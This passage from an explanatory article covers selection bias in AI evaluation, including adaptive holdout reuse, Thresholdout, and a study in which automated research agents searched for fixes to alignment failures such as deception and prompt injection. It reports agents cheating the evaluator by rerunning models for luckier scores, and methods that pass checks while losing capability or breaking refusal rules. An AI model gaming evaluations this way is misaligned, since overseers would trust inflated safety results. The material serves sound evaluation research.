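Another common rule is to accept any change that raises the score. If a change lowers honesty by 2 points and the noise is also 2 points, the change will appear to help 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 1 point. When such a change is accepted, its measured effect is therefore too high by about 3 points on average, or 1.5 times the noise, according to the same paper. A loop that proposes mostly harmful changes and keeps the ones that seem to help can make a model steadily worse while its recorded score rises.

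Public leaderboards have the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a correction that resamples the test tasks, calculates how often each model would take each rank, and adjusts the scores for selection. It applies this to 173 models on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, where the two tied leaders scored 79.2%. The usual formula gives each of those scores a standard error of about 1.8 points, without adjusting for selection.

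### Building on earlier scores

The figures above assume that the developer fixes the list of candidates before testing. In practice, people and AI agents use the scores to design the next candidate, which can inflate scores much faster. Suppose the company tries 25 changes to its training recipe that have no real effect, and measures each with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best one will seem to help by about 2 points. If the company combines all the changes that seemed to help, and their effects on the test items add up, the combined recipe will score about 10 points higher on those items and no higher on new ones.

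*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where a team's public leaderboard score can keep improving while its true performance does not. Once a team changes its model because of a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and the score is no longer a fair estimate. Writing down the whole procedure in advance prevents this, but Hardt considers that too restrictive for most modern work.

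The alternative is to limit what the held-out set reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out items:

1. The developer asks for an average score, such as the pass rate of a new version.
2. Thresholdout computes the average on the training items and on the held-out items.
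3. If the two differ by less than a threshold of, say, 1 point, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single held-out item has much influence on any answer, a property known as differential privacy. This keeps the developer from fitting the model to particular items, even by accident. *The Generic Holdout* reports that a set of n items can support a number of questions exponential in n if the developer fixes them all in advance, but only about n if each question depends on earlier answers. A reusable holdout raises that second limit to about n². The limit for Thresholdout applies to answers that reveal overfitting, and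 other questions use up almost none of it.

The guarantee requires far more data than most safety evaluations have. Under the theorem's constants, answering 150 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 5.8 million held-out items, even with a budget of one. The bound is probably very loose, and Dwork and colleagues show the method working on synthetic data. On a test of a few hundred items, using the method is sensible but comes with no guarantee.

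They also give a simpler argument that works at smaller scales. If the answers the developer has seen total k bits, they can have led to at most 2^k different final models. The chance of being misled is then at most 2^k times what it would be for one model chosen in advance. Together with a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, this gives the number of pass/fail items needed to be 95% sure that the final model's score is at most 5 points too high:

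| What the developer sees before the final score | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 2,000 |
| 150 yes-or-no answers, stopping after the third "yes" | 3,250 |
| 150 yes-or-no answers | 21,400 |
| 150 exact scores | about 390,000 |

These are worst cases, since they allow for a search that exploits every answer as cleverly as possible. They still suggest two easy habits: asking whether a version clears a fixed bar instead of asking for its score, and setting the bar high enough that most answers are "no". Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply a similar idea to leaderboards, where a new submission changes the displayed score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. They report that this withstood deliberate attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

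These methods protect against overfitting to particular items. If the honesty judge overrates a certain kind of answer everywhere, Thresholdout won't detect the error, because the judge's averages on training and held-out items will agree. The proof doesn't depend on where the first average comes from, so the company could use the judge's average there and the experts' average as the held-out one. The company would learn only whether the judge and experts roughly agree on each version. The experts would still have to rate every version's answers, which is the main expense.

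The simplest protection against a score inflated by selection is a final test that the developer runs once, on the chosen model only. The score is unbiased as long as the developer doesn't use it to choose or train a model. If the model fails and the developer trains another, the test has become part of the selection, so the next score on it may be biased.

### The search in Anthropic's study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a large search of this kind and several precautions. It is the full report on the study of ten failures mentioned in the first section. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model, and sent it to a separate evaluator. All five agents could see every method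 and score on a shared leaderboard, so the search, with roughly 150 attempts per failure, was heavily adaptive.

The measures had three roles:

- The agents tried to raise their score on three to five benchmarks. For deception these were three parts of MASK. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples.
- The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. For deception this was DeceptionBench.
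- Petri, a tool in which one model probes another over several turns of conversation and a judge rates the worst behaviour, served as the final test. Nobody selected on it.

The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% would get 33%, and one that closed none of the gap on even a single benchmark would get zero, so an agent could not win by exploiting one weak benchmark.

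This precaution mattered because gains on the benchmark used for scoring largely failed to carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) with only one benchmark as the score, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks it had never seen, the gap widened by 11.9% on one and narrowed by 2.0% on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, with three teams that each optimized a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own score, but the average change on the unseen measures was within 0.03 of zero.

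With the full set of benchmarks, the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also beat the untrained models in nearly all the audits. These gains are too consistent to be luck, but their size is less certain. Each benchmark had about 200 test examples on average. If training raises a model's pass rate from 60% to 80%, the noise is roughly 7% of the gap on one benchmark and 3.5% averaged over four. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look better than it is by about 9% of the gap. That hardly matters for deception, where Anthropic reports closing 82% of the gap in one search and 85% on average across repeated searches, but it matters much more for the failure with the smallest gain, 26%.

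The agents understood that luck could help them. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent ran the same model again, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One re-run, of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, which no other kind of cheating did.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

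| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in the audits came from moving up to the middle of the leaderboard. Gains in score beyond that point may have been luck, improvements specific to the benchmarks, or real improvements too small to detect with 100 audits per method. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains really flatten.

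### Selecting against the limits

The search also selected methods that lowered capability but still passed the capability check. A method failed the check only if its confidence interval on at least one of three general benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's, which in practice took a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Because the check rejects only clearly demonstrated drops, it lets some real ones through, and a search over 150 methods will tend to find methods with such drops.

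Longer searches on larger models showed the same pattern with refusals. On a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents spent a week searching for ways to reduce ten failures at once, with Petri as the score and a rule against refusing more harmless requests than before. The best method overall scored 48.0 but broke the rule. The best method that met the rule scored 21.6, and it only just qualified, with its confidence interval starting exactly at the limit.

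Petri was the score in these runs, so it could not also be the independent test. The same is true of the result closest to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the audits of the smaller models.

### Limiting the search

A KL penalty within each run does not solve this problem. About 63% of the agents' methods included either a KL penalty towards the original model or a replay of ordinary training data, mainly to preserve general ability, but neither limits the choice among the finished models. If one training run in a thousand produces a model that games the test and gets the top score, picking the best of 150 independent runs selects such a model about 14% of the time. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the distribution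 of winners diverges from the distribution of all runs by about 4 nats, however small the divergence allowed within each run.

Developers can apply the methods for stopping partway to the search over training runs. Stopping the search early gives up relatively little of the score, since across the ten failures the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. In the week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, none of the last 112 submissions beat the winner. A developer could also use a quantilizer to pick at random from the top tenth of runs. A rare bad run would then be at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all runs, instead of up to 150 times. If the audit results hold more widely, picking this way would give up little real safety.

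That bound requires runs that don't influence each other. The agents copied and extended whatever was at the top of the leaderboard, so a trick that worked early could spread to most of the leading methods, and a random pick among them would then probably contain it. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' results from each other, the best sycophancy score was 17.1% instead of 23.3%, but they ran only one search per condition, so the difference may be due to chance.
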